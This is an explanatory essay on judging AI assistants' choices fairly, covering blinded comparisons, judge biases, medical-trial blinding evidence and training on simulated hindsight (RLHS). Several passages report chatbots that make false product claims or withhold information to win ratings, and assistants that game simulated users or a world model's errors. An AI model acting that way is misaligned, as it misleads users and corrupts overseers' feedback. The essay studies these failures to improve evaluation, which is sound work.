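Even a new rater with a perfect list may see from the record that the tenant took flat A. In the study by Angelovski et al., outside graders who didn't know whom the manager had picked stayed neutral, while colleagues who knew favoured that person.

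## What does a blinded comparison with the alternatives reveal?

A blinded comparison puts raters of an AI system in the same position as those outside graders. It shows whether the raters would still prefer what happened if they didn't know it had happened.

### The procedure

The developer first saves the situation in which the AI acted. In the tenant's case, this means the instructions, the flats on the market that day and everything the assistant had found out by then. Without this record, nobody can later work out what else the assistant could have done.

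Next, the developer samples alternative actions, for example by rerunning the assistant from the saved point or by drawing other flats from the market. A world model usually has to write the account of what would have followed each alternative, because nobody lived in flat B. The developer also writes up the real three months in flat A under the same headings, at about the same length and in the same neutral tone.

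Tone can strongly affect which answer a judge prefers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text. The models picked the better of two answers. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. With such a judge, a tenant's cheerful diary of a good flat could lose to a dry summary of a worse one.

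The developer then removes signs of which flat the tenant took, such as receipts, photographs, names and the tenant's own verdict, and puts both accounts in the same tense. The order of the accounts should be random. With an AI judge, the developer can ask twice, once in each order, and count the result as a tie if the verdict changes. All eight typed decision models changed some verdicts when the order was reversed, despite instructions to ignore it. The general-purpose language models from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested hardly changed theirs.

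Finally, an uncommitted rater reads the tenant's sealed criteria and both accounts, and decides which flat is better for this tenant. The rater may answer "no difference." The developer saves the answer before anyone looks up which flat was real.

### Why comparing leaves less room for excuses

Someone who rates a single flat can adjust the standard to suit it. A tenant who gives flat A a 7 may have decided that every city flat is noisy and that 7 is fair for a noisy one. In a comparison, a reason only counts if it favours one flat over the other. "You get used to the trains" is no reason to prefer flat A to a flat with no trains. "The commute would have been miserable" might be a reason to prefer flat A, but the rater can see that the commute from flat B is twenty minutes longer and judge how bad that is.

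Even when comparing several flats, a rater who knows which one the tenant took can look for reasons to prefer it. Blinded raters may still be careless or have unusual tastes, but they can't systematically favour a flat for being the one the tenant took unless they can tell which one that is.

A blinded comparison can make each answer much more informative. In the earlier example, a tenant's endorsement raised the odds that they had the better flat by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Suppose blinded raters pick the better flat just 70% of the time. A vote for flat A then raises the odds by a factor of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. It would take about 16 endorsements to provide as much evidence, even if they were all independent. The blinded votes are not fully independent either, since a mistaken account of flat B will mislead every rater who reads it.

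### Measuring the effect of the label

A developer can measure how much people favour whatever happened by running the comparison with labels. Two groups of raters read the same pair of accounts. In one group, the account of flat A carries the label "this is what happened". In the other group, the account of flat B carries it. These invented figures show what the results might look like:

| Flat with the label | Prefer flat A | Prefer flat B |
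|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 68% | 32% |
| Flat B | 45% | 55% |

The label effect is 68 − 45 = 23 percentage points. This is large enough to change which flat wins, since most raters in each group prefer the flat they think the tenant took. If the label helps both flats equally, roughly 56.5% of raters would prefer flat A without it, which is the average of the two groups.

To find out how many ratings the experiment needs, let p₁ and p₂ be the two shares that prefer flat A. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the number of ratings per group is

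n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 0.68 and 0.45, this gives 7.84 × 0.4651 / 0.0529, or about 69 ratings per group and 138 in total. To detect a smaller difference of 5 points, between 52.5% and 47.5%, the developer would need about 1,564 ratings per group. The formula assumes that each person rates the pair once, and the result applies only to that pair. A developer who wants to know about flats in general needs many pairs.

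The label has to move between the flats because a competent assistant usually chooses the better one. If the label always marked the assistant's choice, raters might prefer the labelled flat only because it was better. Chen and Risen found a similar flaw in the free-choice experiments. Moving the label solves this problem, but one group then reads something false. The developer should tell those raters afterwards and keep their answers out of the training data. Unlike in the choice-blindness experiments, the false information is about what happened, not what the raters themselves chose.

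Lukassen and colleagues ran two further checks. They attached an irrelevant note, "software engineer", to one answer or the other to see whether adding any note changed the verdict. They also sent each original prompt twice, because an AI judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt. If a judge reverses 20% of its verdicts when the label moves and 6% when the developer repeats the question, the label accounts for about 14 percentage points. Several of the typed decision models favored an answer labeled as most people's preference or as the work of a famous model. Lukassen and colleagues did not test a label about what had happened, but these results make it likely that such a label would sway some AI judges too.

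### What medical trials show about blinding

In a medical trial, an assessor who judges whether wounds have healed, and knows which patients received the new treatment, may hope that it worked. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) examined 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. It compared the two groups' odds ratios, meaning the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which exaggerates the benefit by 36%.

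For example, suppose half of the untreated patients fail to recover. If the blinded assessors' odds ratio is 0.80, about 44% of the treated patients fail. The unblinded assessors' odds ratio would be 0.80 × 0.64, or 0.51, so they would report that about 34% fail. The treatment would seem to prevent 16 failures per 100 patients instead of 6.

The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than the blinded ones in both groups, so they were not marking down the untreated patients. The difference was 18% for untreated patients and 35% for treated ones. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two kinds of assessor still agreed on a median of 78% of patients. In a typical trial, changing the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed the bias. So a developer can't conclude that blinding makes no difference just because blinded and unblinded raters usually agree.

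The same team found similar results for other kinds of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits by 0.23 standard deviations on rating scales, and also exaggerated benefits measured as the time until an event.

However, the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found almost no average difference in estimated effects between trials with blinded assessors and trials without them. The team, which included Hróbjartsson, compared the two kinds of trial within the same meta-analyses. For subjective outcomes, the comparison covered 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses, and the average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference. The ratio was no lower for the most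 subjective outcomes.

Both results can be right, because the studies compare different things. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared assessors who had judged mostly the same patients, so differences between trials could not explain the result. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which also differ in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest, for example, that trials run under everyday conditions might be less likely to use blinding and might also find smaller benefits, which would hide some exaggeration. Some assessors in "blinded" trials may also have worked out who had received the treatment, and the researchers may have misclassified some trials, either of which would make the difference look smaller. The interval also includes a moderate exaggeration of 14%.

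The 2012 review has its own weakness. Few trials use two sets of assessors, and researchers may do so mainly when they already suspect a problem, in which case the bias in these trials would be larger than usual.

An average can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. The ratios in the 21 trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* also found that a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes, but in an unpredictable direction and by an unpredictable amount. In feedback on AI, if half of the raters want the assistant to succeed and the other half distrust AI, the average label effect could be zero even though the label influences almost everyone. Developers should therefore check both the average effect and how it varies between raters and between pairs.

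Later reviews lean towards the view that blinding matters. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 41 studies of both kinds and concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits when the outcome is subjective, with a ratio of 0.69. *The impact of blinding on trial results* is more cautious, rating the evidence from comparisons between separate trials as low in certainty and the evidence from comparisons within a trial as moderate. For AI feedback, I would give more weight to the comparisons within trials, because a developer wants to know whether the same rater would judge the same case differently after learning which outcome was real.

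### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Hróbjartsson and colleagues mention forensic science as another field where researchers have reported or discussed observer bias. Complete blinding is often impossible there, because an analyst who compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA has to see both at some point. Crime-scene DNA can be faint or come from several people, so the analyst has to decide which marks on the readout are real and which are noise. An analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile may accept a faint mark because it matches the suspect and dismiss another because it doesn't.

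Sequential unmasking deals with this by controlling the order in which the analyst sees information. The analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample by itself and records which marks count, then sees the suspect's profile and compares the two. If the analyst later changes the first interpretation, the record shows what changed and when. The analyst never sees information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession.

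A developer could use the same approach when some of the evidence would reveal which flat was real. The rater first sees both flats' floor plans, noise levels and journey times, and records a preference. They then read the tenant's repair requests, which exist only for flat A, and may revise that preference. If many raters switch to flat A after reading a list of broken appliances, the repair requests can't be the reason, and they are probably responding to learning that flat A is the real one. If many switch to flat B, the developer has learned something useful about flat A that full blinding would have hidden.

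### AI judges and earlier scores

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested whether developers can leave everything in an AI judge's prompt and tell the judge to ignore what it shouldn't use. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked the earlier score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text's quality.

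Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's scores fell by only 0.025 points. The earlier score may not explain the whole drop, because the prompt also gave the attempt number and described the text as a revision. These models are fairly old, so newer ones may respond differently.

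On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 usually gave a score starting with 5 when the prompt contained no earlier score. When it did contain one, the new score almost always started with 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The presence of a failing score seems to have mattered more here than how low it was.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on one summarization task, and neither helped. Without a remedy, the added information lowered the score by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 points with a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes, and 0.63 points when the model had to reason step by step through each criterion before scoring.

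The warning did help in another test, in which GPT-4.1 sorted 219 real marketing messages into three categories. Adding a wrong earlier label to the prompt reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the wrong label. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help. Because a warning can work for one task and fail for another with the same model, a developer would have to test it on each task.

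Deleting the information is easier and safer. An AI judge comparing two flats should start a new conversation for each pair, and its prompt should not include the tenant's satisfaction score, an earlier judge's verdict or a note that this is the second review. A developer measuring the judge's bias should also remember that many answers about a few cases are evidence about only a few cases. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid scores but calculated their uncertainty from the 20 texts.

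### How the real history gives itself away

Real life contains odd details. In flat A, a neighbour practises the trombone on Sundays and a parcel ends up on the roof. The world model's account of flat B may contain only likely events, so raters could soon learn to recognize the real flat by its odd details.

Blinding fails in similar ways in medicine. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which X-rays clearly revealed the new treatment, for example by showing ceramic material. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a pilot trial by LeLaurin and colleagues, who asked the assessors to guess each participant's group. The guesses were related to the true groups, perhaps because participants had said things that revealed their group.

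A developer can run the same check by asking raters, after they have stated a preference, to guess which flat was real. If they are right about half the time, the blinding has probably worked. A higher figure is harder to interpret, because if the assistant usually picks good flats, raters who assume that the better flat is the real one will often be right without noticing any clues. Asking raters to explain their guesses helps. If they say that the flat sounds like a nicer place, there is no problem, but if they say that nobody would make up a detail like the trombone, that detail has given the real flat away and the account needs editing.

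In most cases, it seems better to reduce both accounts to the same short form, with the noise level at 5 a.m., the journey time, the monthly cost and the number of repairs, than to have the world model invent similar details for flat B. If the details were invented, raters might base their preference on a fictional neighbour. The short form leaves out the trombone, which may be what makes the flat unbearable, so the developer could use sequential unmasking for details that don't fit.

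### Who picks the alternatives

Flat A can look good or bad depending on what the developer compares it with. Suppose it was the sixth best of the ten flats on the market for this tenant. It would beat the four worse flats and lose to the five better ones, so it would win four times out of nine on average against a flat chosen at random from the others. Blinding doesn't change this, because every rater honestly prefers the better flat in each pair.

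The choice of alternatives can be biased even if nobody is trying to cheat. If the developer generates them by running the assistant again, and the assistant only searches near railway stations, flat B will never appear. The comparison then shows whether flat A was a good choice by the assistant's own standards. A better set would include some flats drawn at random from the whole market, the best flat that a different searcher could find in the same time, and the option of staying in the old flat. The developer should fix the rules for choosing alternatives before learning how things turned out, and someone who doesn't benefit from a good result should apply them.

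The starting point of the comparison also matters. A tenant might ask an assistant on Monday to find a flat, only for the assistant to waste four days and begin its search on Friday, when three bad flats remain. If the developer starts the comparison from a snapshot of the situation on Friday, the assistant can win every time by choosing the least bad of the three. Training on those comparisons would not discourage the delay and might even reward it. If the snapshot is from Monday, the alternatives include the better flats that the assistant missed.

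Unfair comparisons can also work against the assistant. A friend of the tenant's may have rented out a lovely flat without advertising it. The assistant couldn't have found that flat, so losing a comparison with it would not be evidence of a bad search.

### Real luck against imagined averages

The world model's account of flat B may be wrong, and a blinded rater cannot tell. Even an accurate model can make the comparison unfair, because what really happened includes good and bad luck, while a prediction usually describes what is most likely.

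Suppose there are twenty things that could go wrong in any flat, such as a burst pipe or a broken lift, and each has an independent 5% chance of happening within three months. An imagined account that follows the most likely course of events would include none of them. But the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so most real accounts would include a mishap. Raters would then prefer the imagined flat too often, even if both flats were equally good. This bias is the opposite of rationalization, so the two could partly cancel out in the overall results without the developer noticing.

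The world model could instead include mishaps at random, as often as they really occur. Alternatively, a developer with many users can sometimes avoid imagined outcomes altogether by comparing real people, as a medical trial compares treated and untreated patients. If another tenant with nearly the same criteria took flat B, the rater can compare two real histories, which also solves the trombone problem. The two tenants will still differ in other ways, so this only works with many such pairs, preferably where chance decided who got which flat.

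### The person who lived through it

Nobody can blind the tenant to which flat they have been living in. Patients who report their own symptoms are in the same position if they know which treatment they received, and their bias may be larger than that of outside assessors. Wang and colleagues give a ratio of odds ratios of 0.36 for patient-reported outcomes when patients are not blinded, compared with 0.69 for subjective outcomes when assessors are not blinded. They have only moderate certainty in the figure for patients.

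That figure may depend heavily on one kind of treatment. A ratio of 0.36 corresponds to about 0.56 standard deviations, the same result that Moustgaard and colleagues quote from an earlier review of trials in complementary and alternative medicine. In MetaBLIND, the ratio for unblinded patients was 0.91, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.34, so the effect could be large or absent. Patients who know they received a treatment may also actually feel better because they expect to, in which case their reports would not be wrong.

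The tenant can still help with a blinded comparison by supplying facts, such as how often the trains woke them, while the developer keeps the tenant's opinion of the flat separate. Suppose the blinded raters prefer flat B by a wide margin, but the tenant insists on flat A. The tenant may be rationalizing, but they may also have discovered that they enjoy living near a station, which they couldn't have included in criteria written before moving in.

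## Can simulated hindsight replace waiting for real outcomes?

The world model used to simulate flat B in a blinded comparison can also simulate flat A before the tenant signs anything. A rater can then judge the assistant's advice with its likely consequences in view, without anyone having to live through them first. Experiments with shopping chatbots suggest that this works well against false promises. It is much less clear whether it also reduces rationalization, and the ratings depend on predictions about flats and people that may be wrong.

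### The procedure

Liang and colleagues released the method in January 2025 and published it in July 2026 as Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). Language models fill every role in training.

In the shopping version, Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, plays a customer who needs a product with one particular feature, such as a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and wants to pay as little as possible. The store has three dishwashers. The chatbot can see the price and eight features of each one, though some features are listed only as "not specified". The customer has to ask the chatbot for this information, and then either buys a dishwasher or leaves without buying one. Llama then acts as the world model and simulates what follows, for example that the new dishwasher has fixed racks. The customer judges the chatbot only after this, by comparing its service with that of a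 second store's chatbot. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

For comparison, they trained other chatbots on judgments that the customer made before learning any consequences. They also varied how much the customer learned. With partial hindsight, the customer learned only whether the product they bought had the feature they needed, while with oracle hindsight, they learned the full facts about all three products.

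In the tenant's case, the assistant would recommend flat A and a simulated tenant would take it. The world model would predict the next three months, and a rater would then score the advice. RLHS therefore includes predicted outcomes in the reward, whereas MONA deals with the same problem by leaving later outcomes out.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

In the terms that Liang and colleagues use, the foresight value is the utility a person expects given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the utility the person can expect given what the world model believes. In simplified form,

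foresight value = Σₛ b(s) × EU(s)

hindsight value = Σₛ w(s) × EU(s)

where s is a possible state of the world, EU(s) is the person's expected utility if s is the true state, b(s) is the probability the person gives to s, and w(s) is the probability the world model gives to it.

Suppose flat A is worth 8 to the tenant if the bedroom is quiet and 3 if it is noisy. The tenant first puts the chance of quiet at 30%, so the foresight value is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5. Then the assistant falsely writes that the station is "barely audible". The tenant's estimate rises to 90% and the foresight value rises to 7.5, a gain of 3 points for the assistant. The world model has access to the railway timetable but not the message. It gives a 20% chance of quiet, so the hindsight value is 4.0 both before and after the message.

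This only works if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The assistant can still influence which flat the tenant takes, but if it talks the tenant into a noisy one, the world model describes a noisy flat and the rating falls.

### What the theorem covers

A simulation has to stop somewhere. Suppose it shows steps 0 to N and leaves out everything later. Liang and colleagues show that a comparison between two courses of events can then be wrong by at most

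γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before it. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards span a range of 1, two courses of events can differ by at most 10 points in total. The error is at most 1.09 points at N = 20 and 0.046 points at N = 50.

The theorem then applies this bound to a Boltzmann-rational rater, who usually prefers the better option but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer of them when the gap is large. The probability that this rater prefers the first option is

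1 / (1 + e^(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two options and β is how consistent the rater is. If β is 1 and the first option is truly better by 1 point, a rater who could see the whole future would prefer it 73% of the time. A rater who sees 20 steps might prefer it anywhere between 48% and 89% of the time. With 50 steps, the range narrows to between 72% and 74%.

However, a Boltzmann-rational rater does not rationalize, so their mistakes don't favour the option they happen to have. Suppose flats A and B are worth 3 and 8 to the tenant. A Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 1 would prefer flat B more than 99% of the time. In the earlier formula, rationalization with λ = 0.8 shrank this 5-point gap to 1 point, which lowers the probability to 73%, and no number of extra steps would raise it again. If the assistant's messages raise the rating of flat A to 7.5 while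 a better flat is accurately rated 7, the rater will prefer the worse flat 62% of the time. The theorem therefore supports hindsight as a remedy for false forecasts, but it assumes that raters don't rationalize.

### What happened in training

Liang and colleagues gave every simulated purchase decision a true utility that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who paid $950 when the cheapest suitable product was $770 scored 0.81.

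They trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a reward model scores new answers that the chatbot writes during training. With immediate feedback, true utility averaged −0.71, so customers would have been much better off leaving without buying anything. Yet their satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. With simulated hindsight, true utility averaged +0.18 and satisfaction 0.41.

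The improvement is large, but +0.18 is still a poor result. For example, 100 customers would average +0.18 if 50 bought a suitable product at the lowest price, 32 bought an unsuitable one and 18 bought nothing.

Immediate feedback did less damage with direct preference optimization (DPO) than with PPO. DPO trains the chatbot on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. With DPO, true utility was −0.51 for immediate feedback and +0.18 for hindsight. One likely reason for the difference between the methods is that PPO lets the chatbot keep trying new answers until it finds ones that score even higher.

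The world model did not need to be much more capable than the chatbot. When Llama-2-7B simulated the consequences itself, true utility after PPO was +0.12, although its simulations were less accurate than the larger model's. Training on simulated hindsight also raised true utility in two other tasks, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses.

Some of the benefit carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on simulated hindsight. Sycophancy, measured by how far the model's answers shifted with the user's stated preferences, fell only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

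Because a language model had played the customers, the researchers also checked its judgments against people's. They asked 30 people to judge each of ten shopping scenarios, and the majority preferred the same store as the model in all ten. This result is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 69%. The majority vote also doesn't show how many people disagreed.

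### What buyers said after learning the result

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about the products on offer. They decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Only buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret column shows the share who returned it.

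| Chatbot's training | First rating | Second rating | Regret | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

The first ratings hardly differ between the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and the one trained on hindsight, so a developer who looked only at these ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either. The ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the chatbot trained on hindsight, which suggests that on-the-spot ratings become more useful when the chatbot is more truthful.

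The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 shows that people will lower their rating of a service they have just praised, even after acting on its advice. The misled buyers' ratings probably fell further, because the average includes people who had bought nothing and people whose product was fine. The second ratings also varied more than the first, as expected if only some people had received bad news.

But it was easy for the buyers in this study to be honest. The researchers told them plainly that their product did not meet a stated requirement, and it is hard to argue that a 4K television is an 8K one. The requirement and the money were not the buyers' own, and the study took about five minutes. A tenant who has paid for flat A and told their friends about it has more to defend, and can argue more easily about whether a bedroom is quiet. The study is good evidence that hindsight exposes false promises,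 but it can't show how well hindsight works against rationalization because these buyers had so little to rationalize.

The study also had only ten scenarios, with answers that the chatbots had generated in advance, so it provides limited evidence about shopping in general.

### Would people defend a simulated choice?

People may be less defensive about a simulated result than a real one. They rationalize partly because they can't undo what they did, but someone who reads about a bad week in flat A before signing the lease can still decide not to sign. They haven't paid a deposit, and nobody will ask them why they moved there.

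Chen and Risen's art-print experiments give this idea a little support, because choosing seemed to matter more when students knew they would get the print they picked. But neither effect was statistically clear, and the experiments were not designed for this comparison.

For now, the claim that simulation reduces rationalization is a conjecture, and some findings count against it. In the choice-blindness studies, people explained why they liked a photograph they had rejected, even though they had nothing at stake. People can also start rationalizing before an outcome, so a tenant who expects to take flat A anyway may start defending it while reading the simulation. Experiments by Gunia and colleagues suggest that an outside rater who imagines being the tenant could feel some of the same urge.

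To test the conjecture directly, researchers could ask people to pick a product and then tell each of them about the same fault. Half would have bought the product with their own money and would have to keep it, while the other half would only imagine owning it. A third group, who had picked nothing, would rate it as outsiders. If the conjecture is right, the imaginary owners' ratings should be closer to the outsiders' than the real owners' ratings are. The fault would need to be debatable, like a slightly noisy fan, because a missing feature is hard to excuse.

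AI judges might also rationalize a simulated choice. Zhuang and colleagues found that a model favoured the chosen candidate more when the prompt described the choice as the model's own. In RLHS, the same simulated customer makes the purchase and then judges the service. A developer could instead give a separate model the conversation, the decision and the consequences, and tell it that somebody else made the decision.

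The world model's output might even contain rationalization. Language models learn from human writing, which often describes people getting used to things. If a developer asks for a diary of three months in flat A, the simulated tenant may well stop noticing the trains by the second month. It seems safer to ask the world model for facts, such as how often a train passes at night, and let the rater judge how living with them would feel.

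### What the customer never finds out

Partial hindsight shows customers only the consequences of what they did. This can go wrong, as in Liang and colleagues' example of a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 models had them, while the $584 model's entry didn't specify. A chatbot trained on partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it and would have learned that its racks were adjustable, so they had no reason to complain.

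Training on partial hindsight discourages a chatbot from making false claims about the product a customer buys, but it does much less to discourage it from withholding information about the others. Customers who leave without buying don't find out how good any of the products were, so a chatbot that talks someone out of a good purchase may never get a bad rating for it. Similarly, someone who is happy in flat A and never hears about flat B can't take flat B into account when giving feedback.

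Oracle hindsight closes this gap by revealing the other products too. In the tenant's case, the developer would have to simulate flat B as well as flat A. Simulating both the same way would also avoid comparing an actual outcome, which depends partly on luck, with an imagined average.

### Errors that training can find

Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's predictions, because the world model never receives the chatbot's answers. But training can still reinforce answers that benefit from errors already in the world model. Suppose the world model has no data on night freight trains and predicts that every flat near a station will be quiet. A chatbot that happens to recommend these flats gets better ratings, so training makes it recommend them more often. More simulated tenants then end up beside a railway, even though the chatbot hasn't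 deceived anyone and the raters are honest.

A wider choice of flats makes this worse. Suppose ten flats are each worth 6 to the tenant, and the world model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest estimate will then average about 7.5, or about 8.5 with 100 flats. In real life, a flat that did well through luck one month will probably do less well the next, but a fixed world model may repeat the same error about the same flat every time, so an assistant can learn to rely on that error.

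In the shopping experiments, the world model only had to determine whether a product had a certain feature, and the product table usually contained the answer. Predicting how three months in a flat will go is much harder, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

Short simulations can also miss slow problems, such as mould that appears in the first winter. If each step is a month, γ is 0.9 and the simulation covers three months, the bound on the error is 7.3 out of a possible 10 points. But a longer simulation gives the world model more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a 98% chance of staying accurate, a 20-step simulation is accurate throughout 67% of the time and a 50-step one only 36% of the time. The theorem shows how the error from stopping early shrinks as the simulation gets longer, but it doesn't account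 for mistakes in the world model.

### How realistic are simulated people?

A fully simulated version of the method also needs a model of the person, which has to make a decision and then judge the result. If this model behaves differently from real users, the assistant learns to serve the model instead of them.

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine AI assistants for maths tutoring or for writing documents. A language model then played each user, using a profile of how that person wrote and behaved, and another model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. When the researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, such as one assistant on problems of one difficulty, the simulated ratings matched the human ones fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing. For individual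 conversations, the correlations were only about 0.36 and 0.33.

Part of this gap comes from people disagreeing with one another. When two people used the same assistant for the same writing topic, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases. No simulation could match both ratings without information about how the two people differed.

The grouped figures matter most to a developer who wants to compare assistants. Even then, the correlation for writing fell to 0.37 when Dou and colleagues compared the nine assistants' overall averages, probably because people had rated seven of them almost equally. In training, the developer rewards individual conversations, so the lower, ungrouped figures are more relevant. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of conversations, unlike errors that all the simulated users share.

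In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found several shared errors of this kind. They had 451 people and 31 language models act as customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, and when something went wrong, they were more likely to try another approach than to complain.

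The simulated customers' ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did on human-likeness and willingness to use it again, though slightly lower on whether it had completed the task. A developer can learn little from such raters' approval.

More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, and better instructions may not be enough either. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Their participants were only playing customers, so people with their own money at stake might differ from the simulations even more.

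A developer can't avoid the problem just by replacing simulated opinions with an automatic check of the result. The customer-service test included a check that compared the final state of a database with the expected one. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people could have been wrong in some of these cases, and other researchers have found faults in the test, but a fixed definition of the outcome can miss what matters to users.

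### Does a better simulation train a better assistant?

Training an assistant with unrealistic simulated users can fail to make it better for real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person. Training with it raised the assistant's average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulated user. But when 283 people compared pairs of assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance.

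The researchers also fine-tuned a model to play the user, training it on messages real users had sent to chatbots. People preferred the assistant trained against this model to the original 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%). Using a larger model to play the user helped only if it had learned from real messages. A larger model without that training may simply write more fluently, which doesn't make it more like a real user.

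Participants in this study chose the better reply at each turn, so the results don't show whether either assistant's help turned out well later. But an assistant's score can rise in simulation without real people finding its replies better, so a developer using simulated hindsight would also need to check whether real people see an improvement.

An assistant can also learn habits that only work on one simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". When the simulated user gave very predictable replies, the agent's training reward stayed high while its performance with a different simulated user got worse. More varied replies led to lower rewards but more stable performance. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) also warns that a simulated user may agree with the assistant's mistakes, so that training rewards them. In RLHS, this could happen if the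 rater still trusted the assistant's claims after seeing consequences that contradicted them.

More recently, *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a model meant to simulate users better, trained on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. In eight test environments, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, whichever of nine unfamiliar models played the user. The agents' training also includes a form of hindsight, because it turns the simulated user's private thoughts and next message into advice on the agent's previous reply. However, all nine test users were simulated, so the comparison doesn't show how well the agents would do with people.

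People will therefore still have to check the results, but they won't have to review every conversation. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers each area and includes easy and hard cases. If people rank the agents differently, the developer should not trust the simulated ranking.

### Learning from events that really happened

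Instead of simulating an outcome, a developer can use one that has already happened. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, to forecast events in the news. The model read only articles published before a certain date and gave the probability that something would happen later. A separate model, which could read later articles but never saw the forecast, determined whether it had happened. The training reward was

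y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

On average, this reward is highest when the forecast matches the true probability. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. A forecast of 0.6 scores −0.67 on average, while an overconfident forecast of 0.9 scores −0.98, because the penalty is heavy when the event doesn't happen. A single result can still mislead, so forecasts should be compared over many events.

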